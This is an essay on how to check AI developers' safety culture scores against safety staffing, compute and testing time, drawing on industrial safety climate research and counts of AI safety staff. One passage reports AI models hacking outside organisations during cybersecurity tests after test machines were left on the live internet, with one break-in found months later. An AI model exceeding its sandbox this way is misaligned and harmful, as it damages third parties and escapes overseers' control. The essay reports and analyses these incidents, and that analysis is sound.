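# Safety staffing, safety compute and pre-launch testing time as checks on AI developers' safety culture scores

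## Why a safety culture score needs something to correlate with

Safety culture is the shared priorities, beliefs and habits that govern how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or profit. A safety culture score is a number or grade meant to measure it. Researchers have surveyed workers in hazardous industries for decades to measure safety culture. Several groups now grade OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems on related qualities.

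Showing that a safety culture score measures culture is harder than producing the score, and the usual way of showing it does not work for AI developers. An alternative is to specify in advance what a sound score should correlate with. Three candidates are the share of staff who work on safety, the share of computing power that goes to safety, and the time a developer allows for testing a model before release.

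### Culture and climate

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident. People used it loosely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive the attention they warrant "as an overriding priority". The group conceded that such attitudes are intangible, but held that they have tangible effects, which an assessor can use to test for them. It also expected every organisation that read a description of good safety culture to reply that it already did all this, so it added an appendix of specific questions.

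*Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a positive safety culture as one that shows commitment to safety over competing demands. A company's behavior is therefore poor evidence of its culture when safety doesn't conflict with its other goals.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is the priority that staff perceive safety to really have at a given time. According to Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, workers face many rules, some of them contradictory, and learn which ones count by watching what managers do when safety and production conflict. If a supervisor tells them to skip safety procedures whenever production falls behind, they conclude that speed matters more, whatever the written policy. A climate survey measures those conclusions. Culture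 consists of the underlying values and assumptions, which change more slowly and tend to outlast a particular manager or a bad month.

*A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* notes that many writers use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably. Strictly, a culture score that comes from a questionnaire is a climate score. It may still be a fair guide to culture, but a survey in the week after a reorganisation could pick up the staff's mood and miss the rest of the culture.

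### What a score looks like

Zohar and Luria's questionnaire for whole organisations has 16 items, all about top management. Workers rate statements such as these:

- "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule."
- "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules."
- "Gives safety personnel the power they need to do their job."

The researcher then checks whether staff agree closely enough for an average to be meaningful and, if they do, averages their answers across the company. If half the staff see safety as a top priority and half don't take it seriously, the company has no single safety climate to report.

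There is no settled list of items for measuring safety climate. In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) pooled 1,504 items from 62 existing questionnaires and discarded most of them, including 570 that did not fit the definition of climate. Some of those concerned how hazardous the job is, but a dangerous job can have excellent management. The final version has 30 items under seven headings, including leaders' commitment, training and rewards.

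Two prominent public gradings of AI developers are based on documents and expert judgement instead of staff surveys. Seven experts graded nine developers for the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The "reporting culture" indicator covers whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns, and the evidence for it is leaders' behaviour, third-party accounts and past incidents. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot independently verify what companies report.

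Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, with "risk culture" as one heading. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. This is a serious limitation here because, in Zohar and Luria's account, workers judge management by the policy it enacts rather than the one it declares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an assessment closer to practice, in which auditors would judge whether a developer's culture drives people to look for hidden faults before they cause incidents, as well as whether policies exist. Such a judgement would probably be better informed, but it would still need checking against something else.

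### Checking a score against accidents

The usual way to check a score is to correlate it with an independently recorded outcome that matters. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Beus and colleagues compared the climate scores of 64 workgroups with the safety incidents their organisations had recorded in the six months before the survey and the six months after. Groups with better scores had fewer incidents in both periods. When only injuries were counted, the link held only for the six months after the survey.

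The relation between safety climate and injuries is usually modest. An earlier meta-analysis by several of the same researchers found a correlation of −0.29 between a group's climate and its past injuries. Squared, that means climate accounts for about 8% of the variation in injuries. Still, nobody disputes that injuries are a real outcome, and there are enough workgroups in the world to detect a weak relation with them.

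There is much less data on frontier AI. The small number of developers (nine in one grading, twelve in the other) limits what any correlation can show, and there has been no series of catastrophes to count. Stelling and colleagues point out that older hazardous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global. A validation study that waited for those harms would come too late to be useful.

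Minor incidents do happen and could be counted instead, but the count depends on how hard anyone looks for them. For example, at the end of July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its models had hacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), it found the three cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, which it announced days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the live internet, and Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known this until additional monitoring caught it.

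In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved during training) had carried out in January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Nobody found it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By then the search covered 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic reported that the scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

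The company's known count rose from zero to three to four over a summer, although at least one of the incidents was months old. A developer that had run the same tests but never searched for incidents would still have a count of zero. If a strong safety culture makes a company search harder, as one would hope, companies with better cultures may have higher counts, and the correlation would have the wrong sign. The incidents are still not evidence of good safety practice, since Anthropic itself listed precautions that it and its partner could have taken. But a raw count mixes carelessness with candour, and an outsider has no obvious way to separate them.

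### The nomological network

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. No single event in a person's life is the true outcome of being anxious, so an anxiety test has nothing definitive to correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that investigators must turn to construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate criterion to compare the test with. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait its makers intend.

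Their tool was the nomological network: the set of stated relations between a trait, other traits and observable quantities. The word comes from the Greek for "lawful", as Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, explains, though the "laws" can be loose statistical tendencies. At least some of them must involve things one can observe. In outline the procedure is:

1. State the trait, clearly enough that other people can accept or reject the definition.
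2. State which observable quantities should vary with it, and in which direction.
3. Measure those quantities, and separately obtain the score.
4. Compare the results with the predictions.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Either anxiety or academic ambition could explain that correlation. Test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, as it should have if it measured ambition. Taken together, these findings fit anxiety better than ambition, although no single finding defines anxiety.

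An observable quantity in the network is therefore only evidence about the trait. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church. If churchgoers did not score higher than other people, there would be reason to doubt the questionnaire. Too close a match between scores and attendance would also be suspicious, because some people who like the church stay at home. Similarly, a culture score that matched the proportion of safety staff exactly would provide no information beyond that proportion.

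Correlations can also help estimate how much of a test reflects what it is meant to measure. Suppose, in another of their examples, that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as defined. Squaring gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (the part that is not measurement error) is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, squaring gives a tentative lower bound of 36% on the relevant part. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. Company size or a talent for public relations could easily be an irrelevant part of a culture score, as arithmetic knowledge is of this test.

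### When a prediction fails

Suppose a developer with a high culture score turns out to have hardly any safety staff. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations:

- The measure is wrong. Perhaps the score reflects well-written policy documents.
- The theory is wrong. Perhaps a strong culture spreads safety work across every team, so that few people hold a safety job as such.
- The test was poor. Perhaps this developer counted its safety staff more strictly than the others did.

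All of these are reasonable, which is dangerous because a defender of the score can always pick whichever one saves it. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who alters the theory after a failure to test the new version on fresh data, and they say nobody can keep claiming that a test measures a trait when results are repeatedly negative. They also say users should not base final decisions on the test until the evidence is in. Even after a success, acceptance is only provisional, since a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated" to be correct.

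Psychology has not met this standard. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the advice to quantify validity with a network, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. There is no reason to expect people who score AI companies to be more disciplined by default, which is a good reason to write the predictions down first.

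### Three predictions

The IAEA's requirements for a sound safety culture include enough experienced staff, the equipment they need, and work done "without undue haste or pressure". For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are people, computing power and time. Each provides a behavioural correlate, an observable act or allocation that should vary with the culture score.

Safety headcount share is the number of staff working on safety, by a stated definition, divided by the number of all staff or all research staff. It should rise with the culture score. If higher-scoring developers had a smaller share than lower-scoring ones under the same definition, that would count against the prediction.

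Safety compute share is the computing power a developer uses for safety work, again by a stated definition, divided by its total computing power in the same period. This share is also predicted to correlate positively with the safety culture score. If a developer's score rose from one year to the next while its safety compute share fell, that would be evidence against the prediction.

The testing window runs from when testers first get access to a near-final version of a model to when the developer decides to release it. The prediction is that developers with higher scores have longer windows. It would count against this prediction if high-scoring developers cut their windows as sharply as low-scoring ones when a rival announced a launch.

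All three checks concern resources, which weakens them as a set. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about different kinds of things, and a company with plenty of money might be generous with staff, compute and time without caring much about safety.

The score and the correlates also have to come from separate sources. Zohar and Luria's items already cover schedules, spending on safety training and the power of safety personnel, so part of any correlation with staffing or testing time would come from measuring the same thing twice. Similarly, Beus and colleagues found that staff ratings of climate and of safety behaviour correlated so highly that they were statistically indistinguishable, and they recommend getting reports of behaviour from someone else. For AI developers, the data on staffing, compute and testing time should come from payroll, computing logs and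 release records, and the score used in the test should leave out the resource items. Expert grades have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies after seeing their answers to a questionnaire that includes questions on safety practices and teams.

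## Why culture should show in budgets and schedules

The three predictions rest on a theory of how staff work out what their employer cares about. Dov Zohar, a psychologist who has studied safety climate since 1980, treats it as staff's judgement of how much priority safety gets relative to other goals. Safety may pay for itself in the long run, but in the short run it competes with a company's other goals. In factories, for example, production speed and costs compete with "nonproductive investments" in safety (Zohar, 2014). A manager can say that safety matters without giving up anything, but stopping the production line reduces output.

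Staff can't learn much from one such decision, so, according to Zohar and Luria, they look for a pattern across many. The same researchers had earlier studied conflicts between safety and the mission in army units. Units whose leaders favoured safety more often had higher climate scores, and soldiers agreed more closely with each other when their leaders were more consistent. Zohar (2016) describes staff asking whether Joe was rewarded for meeting a deadline even though he broke some safety rules. If he was, breaking the rules is the rational choice for everyone else.

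Zohar and Luria also distinguish staff's views of top management from their views of their own supervisor. Top managers set policy and allocate money, while supervisors decide how closely to follow the policy on a busy day. A supervisor can be careful about safety even in a company that rushes its launches. Top managers control budgets, hiring plans and launch dates, so these should be compared with staff's ratings of top management.

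The leaders of an AI developer make the same kind of choice. An engineer on the safety team could be building a product, the chips that run a safety experiment could be training the next model, and a rival may launch first during a week spent on testing. If leaders give safety a high priority, they should commit more staff, chips and time to it despite these tradeoffs, and their staff should notice.

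### Three ways to get a correlation

If developers with higher culture scores turn out to have larger safety teams, at least three processes could have produced the match, and not all of them would support the score.

A developer's culture could influence how it allocates resources. Leaders who put safety first approve safety posts, and the managers below them do not take resources from the safety team when a launch slips. The predictions assume this process, which supports the score most directly because the score would then reflect whatever drives the allocation.

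Resources could also improve culture, or at least staff's opinion of it. He, Wang and Payne (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, combined 136 studies of what shapes safety climate. They argue that employees who must meet strict deadlines whatever the consequences will infer that safety is not a priority. They also describe a slower process, in which an organisation comes to resemble the people it attracts, selects and keeps. Through this process, a developer that hires many safety researchers could change its culture, since it would have more staff who may object in meetings.

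This second process gives the score partial support. The score would reflect something real, but it might be little more than an indirect measure of the safety team's size. A company could then raise its score by hiring safety staff, without changing what its leaders do when safety conflicts with a launch date. Zohar's theory includes both processes, since leaders' priorities shape allocations and staff infer those priorities from the allocations. A correlation produced by both processes would therefore be consistent with the theory, but it would leave open how much information the score adds to the headcount.

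Finally, wealth or regulation could affect both a company's safety resources and its culture score. A rich company can afford a big safety team. It can also pay well, and contented employees may answer any survey more favorably. The score would then correlate with safety resources even if it measured only contentment. A law might force a company to hire safety staff and also, over some years, change how its people think about risk. If the score rose as a result, it would be correct. A common cause therefore undermines the score only when it affects survey answers in some way other than by changing the culture.

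Timing can help tell these explanations apart. If culture affects resources, developers with high scores this year should protect the safety share of their budgets next year, particularly if money is tight. If resources affect culture, a change imposed from outside, such as a law setting a minimum testing period, should be followed by a change in scores. Rich companies have more of everything, so using shares instead of totals removes part of the effect of wealth. Some of the effect remains, because a rich company may also find a larger share easier to spare.

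### Evidence from factories and power plants

Zohar and Luria came close to testing the link between climate and what top management pays for. They surveyed 3,952 production workers in 36 plants that made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. Over the following three months, a senior safety inspector audited each plant on engineering matters such as noise, fire and toxic hazards. Controlling these hazards depends on decisions by top management, and often on spending. Company-level climate correlated 0.46 with the audit scores and accounted for about 21% of the variation between plants. The correlation is a rough estimate because there were only 36 plants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.69.

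The researchers also observed how safely people worked on seven random visits to each group. Company-level climate correlated only 0.20 with that behaviour, and it influenced behaviour through the climate that supervisors created in each group. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Staff's opinion of top management is a better guide to what top management controls than to whether a particular worker wears goggles.

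However, routine work may explain part of the 0.46 correlation between climate and audit scores. Workers also rated how repetitive and rule-bound their jobs were, and plants with more routine work had higher climate scores (a correlation of 0.58) and better audits (0.42). These figures imply that among plants with equally routine work, the correlation between climate and audit scores would be about 0.29. With 36 plants, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. But adjusting for routine work probably also removes some of the effect of culture, because managers who care about safety tend to write detailed procedures.

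The largest study of a single high-hazard industry comes from US nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of randomly chosen staff at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. About half of those invited replied, giving 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 items under nine headings. The researchers compared each site's average answers with 11 indicators that the industry or its regulator already collected, for 2010, the year of the survey, and 2011. Nuclear accidents are too rare to correlate with survey answers, so the indicators measure less serious problems.

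The table gives the correlations for eight of the indicators and omits the other three, which are narrower counts derived from inspection findings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and a negative number means sites with better culture scores had less trouble.

| Indicator | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
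| Inspection findings that inspectors traced to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of oversight the regulator imposed | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations across all 11 indicators and both years, 21 were negative and 13 were significant. Chance alone would give about one significant correlation. The significant ones ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey accounts for between 7% and 20% of the variation in those indicators.

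I would not give every row of the table equal weight, because inspectors assign findings to wider weaknesses using categories that the regulator regards as related to safety culture.

That row therefore compares one judgement of culture with another. The chemistry row is a cleaner test because it depends on measured concentrations of impurities and corrosion products. Its correlation was −0.27 in the year of the survey and −0.45 in the year after. Every site had the same regulator, so differences in regulation can't explain much of this, but differences in the owners' wealth might, because these are simple correlations that don't adjust for it.

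The items under the heading "prioritizing safety", including one on whether nuclear safety comes before production goals, mostly had weaker correlations with the indicators than the whole survey had. This is awkward for Zohar's theory, because if priority is the core of climate, those items should have the strongest correlations. The result could be due to measurement. The heading has only four items, and site averages on it correlated 0.90 with the full score, so the two are hard to distinguish in this study.

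Morrow and colleagues summarise three earlier meta-analyses, whose figures resemble their own. The meta-analyses found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety climate and accidents or injuries. Correlations with safety behaviour that employees reported themselves were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, probably in part because the same people supplied both sets of answers.

The meta-analyses disagree about whether safety climate scores are more strongly linked to later accidents or to earlier ones. Clarke (2006) found a stronger link when accidents followed the survey (about −0.35, from six studies) than when they preceded it (about −0.22, from 25). Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, analysed individual and group surveys separately and found the opposite for groups, with correlations of −0.29 for past injuries and −0.24 for later ones. The gap is small, and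 they conclude that influence runs both ways, with staff revising their opinion of the company after people get hurt. If an injury can shift a climate score, a hiring round or a rushed launch presumably can too.

Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period after the survey. A culture score for an AI developer should therefore be compared with allocations from the months around it. Most research on the causes of climate can't establish the direction of causation because, as He and colleagues point out, it usually measures climate and its supposed causes at the same time. They found that the links tended to be stronger in health care than elsewhere, but the same problem applies there.

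None of these studies compares a culture score with a recorded budget or headcount. The best-known account of culture, budgets and schedules together is the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the loss as the foam did. It described a programme that had been through years of cuts to money and staff, with managers working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it.

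This is vivid evidence that tight resources and weak culture can occur together, but one organisation isn't enough to show a correlation, and investigators who start from a disaster tend to find faults. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Much of the pressure on NASA's budget came from the White House and Congress, so the case fits the idea that resources shape culture at least as well as the idea that culture shapes resources.

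### When the survey asks about the budget

Zohar and Luria's questionnaire is not the only one that includes questions about resources, so part of any correlation between a culture score and resources may arise because the score already reflects answers about resources. Beus and colleagues cite a review that lists work pressure among the five most common themes in climate questionnaires. Many American hospitals use a survey from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that includes questions about whether a unit has enough staff for its workload. A researcher who correlates scores from that survey with the number of nurses is partly correlating the number of nurses with nurses' own reports of staffing.

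A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Take a survey with 16 items, four of which ask about staffing and other resources. Suppose that:

- the average of the four resource items correlates 0.8 with the company's true safety headcount share, because employees can see how many colleagues they have
- the average of the other twelve, on matters such as whether managers listen, has no correlation with headcount share
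- the two averages correlate 0.5 with each other and vary equally from company to company.

The resource items make up a quarter of the score, so its correlation with headcount share is

(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ √(0.25² + 0.75² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.

With six resource items instead of four, the correlation would be about 0.34. Correlations of this size are typical of published research on climate and accidents, but here they would show only that employees can accurately report their resources.

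The remedy is to drop the overlapping items and recompute:

1. Before anyone sees the resource figures, have several people mark every item that mentions staff, equipment, money, computing power or time.
2. Recompute the score without those items.
3. Correlate both versions with the resource figures, and publish both results.
4. Repeat the exercise after dropping the same number of items at random. A shorter survey is less reliable, which lowers correlations a little whatever the items are about.

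If the correlation remains after step 2, the score has passed a real test. If it largely disappears in step 2 but not in step 4, the overlap was producing it.

Beus and colleagues did something similar to the first step, but for a different kind of stray item. Four raters marked the items in 29 climate questionnaires that fell outside the definition of climate, with the authors' names removed. Questionnaires with more of these items had stronger correlations with past injuries. Many of the items were about how dangerous the job is. On their own, items of this type correlated −0.47 with a group's past injuries, against −0.29 for climate scores overall, although the −0.47 comes from only 28 groups. The researchers compared different questionnaires and did not recompute the scores for any single one, so other differences between the studies may have contributed.

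Morrow and colleagues published the correlations for each heading, which allows a rough version of the check. The heading on willingness to raise concerns has six items, about matters such as whether people are afraid to report their own mistakes. Its correlation with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 was −0.29, compared with −0.37 for the whole survey. Its correlation with chemical impurities in 2011 was −0.36, compared with −0.45. These correlations are weaker, as one would expect from a tenth of the items, but they aren't close to zero. The results for training, the heading nearest to a resource, were inconsistent. It had the strongest correlation of any heading with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, and almost none in 2011, at −0.09.

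One limit of dropping items is that answers to climate surveys are correlated with one another. Zohar and Luria cut their company-level questionnaire from 27 items to 16, and the short and long versions correlated 0.94. That is reassuring about reliability, but it also suggests that a general impression of management affects every answer. Employees who are pleased about a big new safety team may rate their managers as better listeners, and dropping more items will not remove that effect.

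One can also drop too many items. How managers behave when work falls behind schedule is central to what Zohar means by climate, so a survey with no items about it would measure something else. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires that left out parts of climate had weaker correlations with past injuries. A reasonable compromise is to drop only the staffing items when comparing scores with headcount, and only the schedule items when comparing them with testing time.

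### From routine operations to research

Most of this evidence comes from people who do much the same work every day, under written procedures, in places where the hazards are well known. An AI developer is a different sort of workplace, but the basic mechanism should carry over. Its staff also face conflicting goals and watch how their leaders handle them. In either setting, staff who see that the company always ships on the date can infer that the date matters most.

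The nuclear results probably transfer better to AI developers than the factory ones. Injury studies cover harm to workers, who have an obvious reason to be careful, whereas the worst harms from an AI system would mostly fall on other people. In the nuclear study, the culture score was related to how well the plant ran, but not significantly to accidents among its workers. A culture score for AI developers is likewise supposed to measure care over a system that could hurt outsiders.

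A company-wide average is less informative when work is not routine. Zohar and Luria reason that detailed procedures leave supervisors less room to set their own priorities. Their data give some support to this: groups within a plant differed less in climate where work was more routine (a correlation of −0.24). Research has few such procedures, so the team that trains a model and the team that tests it may have quite different climates. A score for an AI developer should therefore include the spread between teams as well as the average.

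Safety spending is weak evidence of a developer's priorities when it also improves what the developer sells. A factory that pays for a guard rail gives something up, because the rail makes no product. But customers want a model that follows instructions reliably, so an AI developer with no interest in safety would still pay people to build one. The predictions should hold best for work that a developer would be unlikely to do for commercial reasons, such as looking for dangerous abilities whose discovery might delay a launch.

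Research staff also get less feedback from accidents than factory workers, who adjust their view of management when someone is hurt. Few people at an AI developer have seen their product cause a disaster, so they may rely more on visible signs such as team sizes and launch dates. If so, the correlation between scores and resources could be stronger than in a factory but weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because staff would be basing their answers on those same resources.

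The studies of power plants and factories give little reason to expect a correlation much above 0.4, which is hard to detect in a small group. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations between safety climate and accident rates had the expected sign, but none was statistically significant.

Testing time is the hardest of the three resources to carry over from other industries. Power plant operators know from long experience how many hours an inspection takes, so a shortened one is easy to spot, but nobody has that experience with a new AI model. The Columbia board criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as a routine, operational vehicle when it was still experimental, and a fixed testing period for AI models would risk repeating that mistake. Three weeks may be more than enough for a minor update but dangerously short for a model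 with abilities its testers have never seen before.

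## Counting the people who work on safety

Measuring safety headcount share requires deciding who counts as safety staff. Published estimates for OpenAI run from about 15 people to about 200, and differences in definition probably account for most of that gap. With an agreed definition, a payroll department could count safety staff exactly, so headcount share ought to be the easiest of the three correlates to measure.

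### Who counts as safety staff

AI developers use the word "safety" for several different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Misuse-prevention staff build filters that stop customers from doing harm, and content moderators review what gets past them. Security engineers keep outsiders from stealing the model, while policy staff write rules and deal with governments. A count of safety staff could include anything from the alignment researchers alone to all of these groups.

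The safety share can be calculated as a fraction of all staff or of research staff. Total staff is easier to find, but it depends on how a company does business. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that Google's existing sales organisation distributes Google DeepMind's models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring large sales forces of their own. They also found xAI advertising 27 jobs in human data, such as labelling, which other developers tend to outsource. Having salespeople and labellers on the payroll lowers the safety share, although hiring them has nothing to do with safety.

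The following example, with two invented developers, shows how much the definition matters.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Research staff | 500 | 400 |
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 80 |
| Everyone in a safety job | 120 | 600 |
| **Alignment researchers ÷ all staff** | 3% | 2% |
| **Alignment researchers ÷ research staff** | 12% | 20% |
| **Everyone in a safety job ÷ all staff** | 6% | 15% |

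Alder has the higher share of alignment researchers among all staff, but Birch is ahead on the other two definitions. Birch sells a chatbot to the public, so it has a large sales force, which lowers its share of alignment researchers, and 400 content moderators, who make up most of its 600 safety workers. Without the moderators, Birch's 15% would fall to 5%, below the figure for Alder, which has no moderators.

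Suppose Alder also has the higher culture score. The prediction that developers with safer cultures employ more safety staff would then hold under one definition and fail under two. Anyone who chose the definition after seeing the figures could get either result.

The best measure is probably the number of alignment researchers and evaluators of dangerous abilities as a share of research staff, because work with little commercial payoff is the better test of a culture score. Some alignment research also improves products, so the fit isn't perfect. Security staff are a borderline case because they also protect trade secrets, and moderators fit poorly because any large consumer service needs them. A narrow count misses useful work, so whoever collects the data should publish the number of people in each job and let others recompute the share.

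Everyone in the numerator of the safety share must also be in the denominator. Otherwise, dividing Birch's 600 safety workers by its 400 researchers would give a safety share of 150%. The count should also use full-time equivalents, so that a researcher who spends two days of a five-day week on safety counts as 0.4 of a person.

### The counts that exist

The best-known figure comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and described the staffing figures as a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, lists roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose the counting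 method or define a safety role.

Testing the prediction requires a figure for each company, so an average over four companies doesn't help. Mentat mentions reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If the total of 373 includes those people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. This estimate is inferred from second-hand numbers, but the gap between OpenAI and xAI is so wide that even an inaccurate count could rank those two correctly. Ranking OpenAI against Anthropic would require a much more accurate count.

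Estimates of total staff are also unreliable. A February column by Olson (2026) put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,000. In March, Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put it at about 1,500. Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic*, last updated in May, gives around 3,000. Anthropic was growing fast, so it can't have shrunk by a quarter between February and March, and at least one figure must be wrong or out of date. A safety staff of 100 would be 5%, 6.7% or 3.3% of the company, depending on the total used.

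Growth can also lower the share of staff who work on safety. Intelligibberish put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. On those figures, a safety team that stayed at 200 people would fall from 4.4% of the company to 2.5%. OpenAI would have to hire about 155 more safety staff to keep the share constant.

A September 2025 count of the whole AI safety field produced much lower figures. It listed 70 organisations with 645 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A separate list of people in policy and other non-technical work had 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic.

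Readers were surprised that the numbers for the big developers were so small. The compiler replied that they were estimates based on published research agendas and results, and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The compiler accepted that this could undercount fast-growing companies and that it left out staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Another critic objected that the exercise measured how many people work at organisations known for AI safety, and so could miss researchers who work on safety full-time elsewhere.

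These objections seem right to me about the totals, but the figure for OpenAI isn't absurd if safety work is defined narrowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave a similar figure in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. He estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024 about 16 remained. He was not counting the other people who, as Goldman notes, worked on the safety of the company's current models.

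Kokotajlo, a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, gave rounded numbers. But Goldman names eight of the people who had left, besides the two heads of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. So an outsider could check a good part of the decline. A total of 200 with no names or job titles is harder to check.

The estimates of OpenAI's safety staff are about 16 for 2024, 15 for 2025 and 200 for 2026. They don't form a series, so they don't show that the safety team grew thirteenfold.

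### Job advertisements and publications

When no headcount is available, an outsider can count things that depend on headcount. Job advertisements are the most convenient because they are public and an analyst can sort every company's by the same rules. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, sorted the leading developers' advertisements in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%.

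The published breakdown has no safety category, but it allows a rough estimate of scale. It lists 21 open chip-design roles at OpenAI, about 3% of the company's openings, so OpenAI was advertising around 700 jobs. Roughly 50 of those would be in research, and some fraction of the 50 in safety research. Some safety jobs, such as those in security or misuse prevention, may be listed under other headings.

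Denain and Hutcheson warn that a job advertisement describes a job the company wants to fill and reveals little about its current staff. One listing might lead to ten hires or to none. Listings for safety jobs can also mislead because resignations create vacancies. A developer trying to replace half its safety team could appear from its careers page to be expanding. Advertisements are therefore most useful alongside some record of departures.

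The growth in sales jobs is also a good reason to divide the number of safety staff by the number of research staff rather than all staff. A developer whose product sells well will hire salespeople, and the share of its staff who work on safety will fall even if its leaders treat safety as they did before.

Publications are another substitute for staff counts. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a language model classify each title as safety, capabilities or other. The estimated safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, roughly the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

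There are good reasons not to trust this result yet. A reader pointed out that the search had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts much of its alignment work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which lowers its safety share. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. From the start, Finke called the analysis an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the real quantity of interest.

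The most damaging objection was that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If a developer publishes 20 safety papers and 60 others in a year, safety's share is 25%. If it produces the same number of each the next year but keeps 40 of the others secret, the share rises to 50%, even though its staffing hasn't changed. Because this measure rewards secrecy, it could easily distort a test of safety culture. The bias can also run in the other direction. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. A developer that discouraged such papers would appear to do less safety research than it did.

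### When a developer dissolves a safety team

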